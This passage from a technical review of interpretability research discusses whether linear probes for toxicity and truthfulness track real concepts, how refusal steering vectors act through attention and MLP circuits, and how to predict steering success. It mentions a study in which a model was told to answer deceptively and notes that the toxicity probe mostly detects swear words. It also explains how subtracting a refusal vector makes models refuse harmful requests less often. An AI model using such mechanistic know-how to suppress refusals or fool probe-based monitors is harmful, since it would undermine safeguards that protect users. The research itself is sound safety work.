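|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Reasoning, Gemma | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
| Toxicity, Llama | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
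| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

The toxicity result in Gemma is the clearest. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by more than half and flipped no tokens, while removing about 350 logit-only features flipped every token and barely moved the score. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability but not another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separable circuits.

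The truthfulness results fit less well. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens, and most of the score depended on the shared features. In Llama there was little to dissociate, because the truthfulness probe at the belief point was only 55.2% accurate and had about 11 probe-only features.

Even for toxicity in Gemma, the shared features matter as much to the score as the probe-only ones. Removing the shared features lowered it by 66 points, compared with 61 for the probe-only features. So the two circuits overlap substantially, and the sets left after removing the shared features are disjoint by construction.

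### Separate machinery, or a signal this token doesn't need?

Much of the dissociation follows from how the experiment selects features. In the two-dimensional example, the insult feature is probe-only because it has little effect on the logit. Removing it should lower the probe score and leave the token unchanged, and removing the misconduct feature should do the opposite. The ablations therefore confirm that the graphs' estimates are roughly right, which is useful because the graphs rely on many approximations. They are much weaker evidence that the model has one mechanism for recognising toxicity and another for choosing words. Any logit-only features above the probe's layer could not have changed the probe's score, because nothing flows back to earlier layers.

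A good control would be to repeat the experiment with a meaningless target, such as a random direction or a probe trained on shuffled labels. If that produced the same double dissociation, the result would have little to do with concepts. Palit and colleagues don't report such a control. Nor do they report removing equally many random features, so it is unclear how many of the 100% flips come from removing hundreds of features of any kind. (The 0% flips after removing probe-only features do show that deleting 190 features needn't disturb the output.)

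A lower probe score also doesn't show that the concept is gone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed probe directions from the activations of small sequence models and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes regained the original accuracy in every case checked, because the activations still held the information in other directions. CTA removes features rather than a direction, but the same check applies. If a new probe could still detect toxicity after the ablation, the unchanged tokens would not show that the model produced them without using information about toxicity.

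No replication of CTA seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later test is in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which examines a truth probe in a task where the output should depend on truth. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it label factual statements True or False. They split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features, then ranked those features by alignment with the probe and separately by the gradient of the True-minus-False logit. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

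Removing 16 features shared by both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. So this probe reads a mixture of features that help determine the answer and features that mostly affect the probe.

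The 6% figure probably understates how much of the probe's signal the model uses, because ranking by alignment ignores whether a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, about as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). This second result is the closer comparison for CTA, whose edges also include the activation $z_s$, although CTA's probe-only set excludes features that also appear in the logit graph.

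The results suggest that the zero flips for toxicity mean only that the next token in those prompts did not depend on the features found only in the probe graph. If the task asked the model to judge toxicity, some of those features might well appear in both graphs.

Another possibility is that recognition and output are stages of one process. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in Gemma-2-2B and 9B on how well they match the input tokens that activate them and how strongly they promote related output tokens. Few features scored high on both. Those with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in late ones. So it isn't surprising if an early slur detector has little direct effect on the output, and it may still influence the output through later features.

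Longer outputs would help to separate these readings. The CTA ablations measure the effect on one token, but the model can attend back to the prompt while it writes every later word. A feature with no effect on the first word could change the tone of the whole reply, or make the model object to an insult two sentences later. One could test this by removing the probe-only features while the model reads the prompt, letting it write a full reply, and comparing that reply with one written after removing a similar number of random features of similar strength.

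A short earlier project, *finding features causally upstream of refusal*, did look at whole replies. It used gradients to trace the projection onto Gemma-2-2b-it's refusal direction back to features ten layers earlier. Adding some of those features at the prompt made the model refuse requests it had otherwise answered, and the refusals cited concerns that matched the features. But the project used only three handwritten prompts, which its researchers called "very cherry-picked", and the refusal direction was already known to drive behaviour. It is still unclear whether CTA's circuits allow reliable control. Jin and Harrasse (2026) name this as the next question in a talk on this line of work, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, because features share space and an edit aimed at one concept may disturb others.

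### What the probes turned out to read

CTA may be more useful for identifying what a probe has learned. Palit and colleagues took the 100 most active features in the probe graphs and used their presence or absence to predict the probe's score on each prompt. This worked best for toxicity, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer. Most of the predictive power came from two features in the first layer, one that fires on insults about mental capacity and another that fires on expletives and slurs.

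That counts against the claim that the probe isolates harmful intent. Each training pair consists of a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite on the same topic, so the probe can't rely on topic. But the rewrites remove the offensive words, so a detector for offensive words can separate the pairs. The features suggest that the toxicity probe is largely such a detector. Someone planning to use it as a monitor would want to know this, and couldn't learn it from the probe's 90% accuracy.

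The other concepts have similar problems. An important truthfulness feature fires on place names, and one of the three truthfulness datasets is about cities. One reasoning feature appears in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts, and it fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual". It may well respond to how one dataset phrases its questions, since the reasoning and recall examples come from different datasets.

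Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model*, examined this kind of design in Qwen3-14B, using a separate dataset for each of three types of reasoning. Their probe was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance after they removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from dataset identity, number of answer options and response length. Because dataset and reasoning type coincide perfectly, removing one also removes the other. The model may still represent reasoning types, but such a probe provides no evidence that it does. The same doubt applies to the reasoning probe in CTA.

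For sentiment, the features accounted for only 8% of the variance in the probe's score at the belief point, and the most informative feature was about equally active on good and bad reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on combining words across a sentence, which a list of present and absent features can't capture. They also note that the list leaves out how strongly each feature fires.

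The feature descriptions also need some caution. The paper describes the same first-layer feature as detecting slurs in the discussion of toxicity and as marking the style of film reviews in the discussion of sentiment. It gives another feature three descriptions, one of which is French-language text.

### Predicting accuracy from the graph's shape

Palit and colleagues also asked whether the shape of a probe graph predicts how accurate the probe is at that layer. They computed 35 statistics per graph, such as the number of nodes, the density of connections and how concentrated the influence is, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. In Gemma, gradient boosting (a combination of many small decision trees) predicted the probes' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91. Ridge regression, a linear method, reached 0.65, and a baseline given only the layer reached 0.08.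 Layers with accurate probes tended to have graphs dominated by a few strong features, especially for toxicity.

The baseline looks so weak partly because some concepts are easier to read than others at every layer. Once each concept's average accuracy is subtracted, the layer alone gives a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.93 for gradient boosting. The test also risks leakage because it held out individual layers of a concept, and from the middle of the network onwards neighbouring layers have nearly the same graph. The training data therefore usually contained a close copy of the test case. In a stricter test that held out a whole concept, the correlation stayed above 0.9 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma. In Llama it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 across concepts, so the pattern does not carry over reliably to a second model.

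The idea comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025), which used the shape of ordinary logit graphs to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The classifier reached an AUROC of 92% on synthetic arithmetic and 70% on school maths problems, compared with 76% and 63% for the best alternatives. The signs of an error differed between kinds of task. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), models answering from retrieved documents had deeper graphs with more evenly spread influence when their answers were correct, nearly the opposite of the concentrated graphs behind Gemma's accurate probes. Probably no single graph shape works well as a sign of accuracy across tasks.

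Palit and colleagues propose graph shape as a "probe-free" sign of how well a model has encoded a concept. But the graph needs a concept direction as its target, and finding one takes labelled examples. Those examples could be used to measure a probe's accuracy directly, with far less computation. The graphs also trace the raw difference-in-means direction, while the accuracy they predict is that of a covariance-corrected version, so the graph and the accuracy figure describe two different probes.

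## Through which parts of a network does a steering vector act?

The refusal studies described earlier started from a direction and traced back to the components that write it. Researchers can also trace forward from a steering vector, by adding it to the residual stream at one layer and looking for the later components that turn it into a different output. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They chose refusal as the test behaviour because steering can reliably increase or decrease it. Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

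### Patching between a steered and an unsteered run

Ordinary activation patching compares runs on two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead run the same prompt twice and change only one thing, adding the vector $s$ with strength $\alpha$ at every token position of layer $\ell$ in one run. The runs are identical before that layer, so the search covers only the edges after it. An edge connects the output of a component $u$ to an input of a later component $v$. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values.

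Path patching could test each edge by inserting its steered value into the unsteered run, but Qwen has 195,865 edges, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the effects with gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}})^\top\, \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{h_\ell + \frac{i}{10}\alpha s}.$$

The metric $m$ is the logit of the steered run's top token minus the logit of the unsteered run's top token. The method averages ten gradients of $m$, taken at increasing steering strengths, whereas plain attribution patching uses only one. Suppose $m$ stays at 0 until the strength reaches 0.5 and then rises linearly to 5 at full strength. The gradient at zero strength is 0, so plain attribution patching would estimate no effect. Of the ten gradients, five are 0 and five are 10, so their average is 5, which is the correct effect.

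A refusal is longer than one token, so the method scores the edges at each token of the reply. The researchers record the steered reply, run the model on the prompt with and without steering, and compare the two predictions for the first token. They then append the first recorded token to both inputs, compare the predictions for the second, and continue to the end of the reply. They skip positions where both runs predict the same token and average the scores over the rest. They then repeat the procedure using the unsteered reply. The data include only prompts on which steering changed the reply, so the circuits can't be used to explain why steering fails.

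The researchers measure faithfulness as they would for an ordinary circuit, with the unsteered run as the contrast. They steer the model but hold every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 required about 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen (8%). The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect on their own. A metric based on the whole output distribution gave similar results in Gemma and Llama.

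So the vector acts through a limited part of the network. But the 85% figure measures a difference in logits at each token, given the recorded reply up to that point, so the circuit alone would not necessarily produce 85% of the refusals. The 16,100 edges are a small share of the total, but they are still far too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

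Cheng and colleagues then compared three ways of making a refusal vector. The first takes the difference in means, and the other two train the vector. Next-token prediction adjusts it until the model produces example replies with the desired behaviour, while preference optimisation adjusts it until the model favours those replies over contrasting ones. In Gemma and Llama, the three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, so they point in quite different directions.

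Their circuits were much more alike. About 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. Two circuits can share most of their edges and still differ in a crucial one, so the researchers also steered with one vector while leaving intact only the circuit found with another. Faithfulness stayed high in every combination, while random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 10%.

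The swaps are good evidence that the three vectors act through similar parts of the network. But the vectors were not fully independent, because some replies from runs steered with the difference-in-means vector were used to train the other two. All three were also added at the same layer. A random circuit is a weak baseline. A better one would be the circuit for a vector for some unrelated behaviour, such as writing formally, added at the same layer. If that circuit overlapped with the refusal circuits just as much, the shared edges would be the main route from that layer to the output and would have little to do with refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so they can't rule this out. If the pathway is specific to a behaviour, it might help predict whether a new vector will work.

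### What an attention head does with the vector

Researchers call the queries and keys of an attention head, which set its attention weights, the QK circuit. Its value and output matrices, which determine what it copies, form the OV circuit and multiply together into a single matrix $W_{OV}$. Leaving out normalisation, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$. Now add $\alpha s$ at every position. Since the weights sum to one,

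$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(h_j + \alpha s)\, W_{OV} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV} + \alpha\, s W_{OV}.$$

The last term is the same wherever the head attends, as long as you add the vector at every position. A head that splits its attention 90/10 between two tokens copies $0.9\,\alpha s W_{OV}$ from one and $0.1\,\alpha s W_{OV}$ from the other, and a 10/90 split gives the same total. If you add the vector at only one position, the head copies it in proportion to the attention on that position.

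Normalisation changes the size of the term but not its direction. The model divides each $h_j + \alpha s$ by its root-mean-square size $r_j$ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight from a vector $\gamma$. The extra term becomes

$$\alpha \Bigl(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{r_j}\Bigr)\,(s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV},$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The sum in brackets varies with the input but is always positive. Cheng and colleagues call the remaining factor, $(s \odot \gamma)W_{OV}$, the steering value vector of the head. You can compute it from the steering vector and the model's weights without running a single prompt.

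Multiplying each of these vectors by the model's output matrix shows which tokens' logits it raises most. Read directly this way, Gemma's next-token-prediction vector gives nonsense tokens such as "httphttps". But one head in layer 16 turns it into a vector that promotes "prohibition" and "forbidding", and the same head promotes similar words for all three steering vectors. A head in layer 17 promotes harm-related words only if you flip the sign of its vector, which suggests that it partly counteracts the steering.

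These readings are suggestive at best. The researchers picked the words in their figures by hand from each head's top 20, and the full lists are much messier. The list for another layer-17 head includes "never" and "malignant", but also "ciudad" and "jButton".

### Blocking one route at a time

Ablations give stronger evidence about which routes matter. To freeze attention, Cheng and colleagues ran the unsteered model on the text so far, saved every head's attention weights, and pasted them into the steered run before generating the next token. They froze the values in the same way. They also ran two narrower tests, one removing only the steering value vectors and the other removing only the part of each MLP block's input that came directly from $s$.

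The table shows the resulting drop in steering success, in percentage points, averaged over harmless prompts steered towards refusal and harmful prompts steered away from it.

| Blocked route | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (QK) | 4.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.83 |
| Values (OV) | 65.5 | 78.0 | 48.5 | 64.00 |
| Steering value vectors only | 47.5 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 47.00 |
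| Direct input to MLP blocks | 26.0 | 63.0 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

Steering made Llama refuse 97% of harmless requests. With attention frozen it still refused 86%, but with the values frozen it refused only 1%. The steering value vectors alone account for almost three quarters of the average loss from freezing the values. (The rows overlap and don't add up to 100, since blocking one route also changes what later components receive.)

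Algebra helps explain why attention matters so little. A head's score for positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of a query from $h_i$ and a key from $h_j$. Adding $s$ to both $h_i$ and $h_j$ creates three new terms, but two of them contain the key made from $s$, which is the same for every $j$. These two terms have no effect on the attention weights, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of the softmax. Only the third term, the dot product of the query made from $s$ and the original key, can change the weights. This argument leaves out normalisation and the encoding of token positions, and the third term could still be large in principle.

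Attention weights matter a great deal in some other kinds of steering. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied vectors added directly to the queries, which can act only by redirecting attention. Removing the main directions in which the keys vary eliminated most of the effect on a truthfulness benchmark, even when those directions covered just 20% of the variance. Steering also caused side effects by drawing attention away from the few tokens needed for reasoning or retrieval. A method that protected those tokens reduced the loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. The finding that attention weights hardly matter therefore applies to refusal vectors in the residual stream, and may not hold for steering in general.

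For those refusal vectors, this result is encouraging for attribution graphs, which also hold attention patterns fixed. The MLP blocks leave a bigger gap in the explanation. Among the most important edges in the difference-in-means circuits, 50% in Gemma, 53% in Llama and 56% in Qwen lead into MLP blocks. Blocking the vector's direct input to the MLPs did as much damage as removing the steering value vectors in Llama, and more in Qwen. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the MLPs closely. The steering value vector is easy to analyse because it is a fixed linear term, but a large part of the steering effect passes through nonlinear MLP blocks that nobody has explained.

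### How much of the vector matters

The same gradients can score each entry of the steering vector. Cheng and colleagues set entries to zero if their average gradient fell below a threshold. This removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen, but kept most of the steering effect. The remaining entries overlapped between the three kinds of vector more than expected by chance.

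The simpler baselines make this less surprising. Steering in Gemma also still worked after about 40% of the entries were removed at random, or after the smallest 80% were removed. The gradients help mainly when even more entries are removed.

Making a steering vector sparse doesn't necessarily make it more precise. On a general text collection, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was 12.8 for unsteered Gemma, 17.6 with the full difference-in-means vector, and 20.1 after the researchers removed 84% of the vector's entries. Adding a version of Llama's vector with only nine of its 3,072 entries led the model to refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, although subtracting it still had much of the full vector's effect. The effects of adding and subtracting a vector may therefore depend on different parts of it.

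### A reasoning vector that mostly picks the opening word

A steering vector can also produce an impressive change through a very simple mechanism. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer, and left the model's weights unchanged.

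In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed just over half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. No layers come after it, so it can only change the logits directly. It promoted the token "To" most, mainly as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the unsteered model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. So this vector mostly gets the model to open its answer in a way that tends to lead to better solutions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the equivalent word was "Step", which had a weaker effect. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding the word worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps promoting it at every later position.

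The penultimate-layer vector passes through one more block, and its route resembles the one for refusal. In Qwen, adding the vector after the attention module kept over half of its gain, which means that much of the effect came through the MLP and the output matrix. The rest came through the values of a single head, while changing any one head's queries or keys did little. Sinii and colleagues explain this with a simpler version of the derivation above, which ignores normalisation. In Llama, bypassing attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest.

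Refusals also tend to begin with stock phrases, so the "To" experiment would be a useful control for refusal steering. One could start the model's answers to harmless requests with "I cannot" and see how much of the steered behaviour follows. Cheng and colleagues score every token, which shows that the vector affects more than the opening, but not how much of the behaviour the opening alone would produce.

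Vectors at different layers may also work differently. Sinii and colleagues found that the change caused by an early vector became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Yet by the end of the network, all the vectors except the last-layer one had caused similar average changes, with cosines of at least 0.75. The three refusal vectors may share a circuit partly because they are added at the same place.

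### Does the unsteered model use this pathway?

The circuits above contain only edges that account for the difference between a steered and an unsteered run, so they don't show whether the model refuses through the same edges without steering. Checking this would require finding the circuit that separates harmful from harmless prompts without a vector and comparing its edges with those above. Cheng and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their results loosely resemble what Weng and colleagues found without steering, since MLP blocks are prominent in both, but the models and measurements differ.

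In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering recreates a model's natural activations. They had a Qwen model turn verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Correct prompts contained ten worked examples, and shuffled prompts mixed up the answers to those examples. They built a steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts, and it restored the right answer on shuffled ones.

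For comparison, they copied the activations at the last token from the correct run into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. The steering vector produced 54% of this effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but copying the natural activation at the chosen layer alone had almost no effect (1.4% and −1.5%). The steering vectors were also 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two runs. When scaled down to that length, their effect fell below 2%. In Qwen, other vectors of the same length as the steering vector, including one from a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one.

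These vectors therefore succeeded without reproducing the natural activation at that layer. Shih and colleagues studied only one task per model, which they chose because steering worked well on it. The model may also normally keep the relevant information at other positions or build it in later layers.

Cheng and colleagues used their difference-in-means vector at a strength of 1, so its length by construction equals that of the average natural difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The objection about length therefore doesn't carry over directly to refusal. However, they added the vector at every position, which is unusual. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats the effect of a prompt as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, and a constant vector can't reproduce that variation.

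*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. This result alone is only a mild concern, because an activation could differ very slightly from a natural one and lead to the same computation. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides evidence that the difference can affect outputs. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering in a straight line took activations far from the curved surface they normally lie on, and the outputs looked less natural than when steering followed that surface.

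The pathway may also cover only one kind of refusal. Cheng and colleagues built their vectors from harmful and harmless requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. In tests on two other models, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five steering directions together did not capture refusal in general contexts.

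## Can a steering vector be checked before it is used?

The steering circuits described above come only from prompts on which steering changed the reply. Steering often has no effect or ruins the text. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three models of up to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question, and had a language model judge 1.4 million replies. Depending on the model and the type of vector, only 11% to 23% of replies expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. These averages include replies steered far too weakly or too strongly, so tuning the strength for each concept would give better results. But tuning requires generating many replies at many strengths, and a check that needed little compute and ruled out bad vectors in advance would save most of that work.

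### Why a readable direction can fail to steer

A probe only needs some difference between two groups of activations, and that difference can be useless for control. It may be a cue that is merely correlated with the concept, like the swear words that the toxicity probe detected. Later components may barely respond to it at the layer where it was found, or later layers may have to transform the information nonlinearly before it affects the output. The difference may also mix several concepts, as in the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues split into features.

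Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for how much a small push can achieve. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities, let $r_c$ be 1 for the concept's tokens and 0 for all others, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that turns a small change $v$ in the activation into a change in the logits. To first order, adding $v$ changes the concept's probability by

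$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_c, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv),$$

where each token counts in proportion to its probability. The three factors are capacity (how much $v$ changes the output at all), responsiveness (how easily the concept's probability can move in this context) and alignment (whether the change favours the concept's tokens).

Suppose $v$ raises the logit of every concept token by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the concept tokens have total probability $q$, the formula gives a change in $q$ of $q(1-q)\delta$. That is $0.25\delta$ when $q$ is 0.5 but only about $0.01\delta$ when $q$ is 0.01, so the same vector has about 25 times less effect in a context where the concept was unlikely to come up.

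Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was sensitive to only a few directions in activation space. Their median effective number was 23 to 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. These directions also changed with context. Low capacity reduced a vector's effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

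Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. When the researchers trained probes only within the sensitive subspace, median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by about 3%. Ordinary probes therefore seem to steer poorly partly because their training does not favour directions that the later layers respond to. But because alignment depends on the context, no single score can guarantee that a vector will work on every prompt.

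### Measuring the training activations

The simplest checks use only the activations that produced the vector. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about personality, attitudes and dangerous tendencies. Each vector was the difference between the mean layer-13 activations for answers that showed the behaviour and for answers that didn't, taken over 250 questions. On 500 new questions per behaviour, Braun measured how much the vector changed the logit gap between the two answers. Steering helped on average, but it moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

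Braun examined two possible predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each question's activation difference and the final vector. Discriminability measures how well the two groups separate when projected onto the line through their means:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections. Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and these correlations were statistically significant.

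Length may explain part of this. When the individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average is short. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement also got a smaller push. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much length matters. Length is a less likely explanation for the questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

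The thesis also gives a reason to be cautious about using agreement as a target. Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, some of which added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The instructions made the differences agree much more closely, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Agreement probably rose because every pair for a behaviour used the same two instructions, so all the differences shared whatever the instructions contributed. Agreement may therefore help to compare behaviours under one kind of prompt without helping to choose which kind to use.

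Better classifiers didn't solve the problem, since logistic regression separated the two groups almost completely even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it looks that a behaviour can be easy to read but hard to control, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifier. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

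*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested similar measures on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability (the slope of the logit gap as steering strength increases) ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and was still 0.74 after controlling for either the layer or the dataset. Directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. An estimate of how many dimensions the differences occupy was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39.

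To find out why the ratio works, they generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus noise from other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction, so a low ratio probably means that the vector is a poor estimate. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the intended concept. The experiment couldn't test this, because the artificial data contained no correlated cue for the vector to pick up instead.

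### Reading a layer through the output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a check that requires no training. The check uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the activations of an intermediate layer, as Weng and colleagues did for refusal. The score is the share of prompts on which the correct answer already ranks first at that layer.

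The logit-lens score predicted steering success much better than an ordinary probe did. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The logit-lens score was zero until late in the network on all five main tasks, which included arithmetic and geography. When Billa tried to steer completions about London towards Paris, steering at a middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect, while steering at layer 22, where the score was above zero, produced "the heart of Paris, France".

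To compare concepts, Billa built 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each and tested them on five models of up to 8 billion parameters. A concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and couldn't be steered. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in Llama-8B and two Qwen models. Across the five main tasks, which differ in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. The score therefore works best for comparing similar concepts.

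For choosing a layer, the rank correlations between the score and the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. In Gemma, the highest-scoring layer was the best or nearly the best for four of the five tasks, but for geography it gave only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. Both the score and the steering effect rise with depth, and controlling for depth left a correlation of 0.51 for the five tasks together.

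One exception is gender, which had a score of 0.50 but almost no steering effect. Billa attributes this to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. This does not fit well with Shafran and Geva's formula, in which responsiveness peaks at a probability of 0.5 and is nearly as high at 0.4. Low capacity or poor alignment seems a more likely cause.

The logit lens may also miss vectors that work through later components. For instance, one of Gemma's refusal vectors gave nonsense tokens when read this way but still steered the model. Billa tested the score only on one-token answers. In a small refusal demonstration, Billa used the separation between the two groups instead of the score.

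None of these checks uses the prompt that the vector will be applied to. Fan and colleagues address this with a short trial run. They generate a few tokens with steering, run the unsteered model on the same text, and give a classifier measurements of how the activations differ. The classifier then predicts whether the full reply will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. For difference-in-means vectors, its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on new ones (1 is perfect). This method takes much less computation than generating and judging full replies, but it requires applying the vector first, and training the classifier took a large set of labelled replies.

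### Before or after the behaviour

The choice of which activations to average may matter as much as any score computed from them. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only this choice, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets. The targets were mentioning particular things such as cats or coffee, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. For emojis, a "prompt only" text contains a question and an instruction to use many emojis, while an "answer only" text is a reply full of emojis. The table shows average success rates, counting a reply as a success if it expressed the target and remained readable.

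| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Texts that already show the behaviour were the worst source of steering vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector comes from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour, while later activations mostly reflect that the behaviour has occurred. They tested this on 16 tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has done most of its work by the time the answer appears. Vectors from just before the answer steered much better than vectors from texts that included the answer.

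Even just before the behaviour, an activation contains much that is unrelated to the target, such as the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed some of this by subtracting the activation for the same ending without the instruction or examples that call for the target. With difference vectors built from averages, subtracting this activation instead of ordinary negative examples raised success from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma, 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama and 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen. These rates are the best over a range of layers and strengths, so a setting fixed in advance would probably do worse.

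This seems to conflict with Braun, who also compared vectors from before and after the answer and found that neither was clearly better. Braun measured the choice between two answer tokens at a single layer, whereas Ye and colleagues judged whole replies and searched for the best layer. It is unclear which difference matters, so a vector that passes a multiple-choice test should still be tested on free text.

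### Directions for correct reasoning

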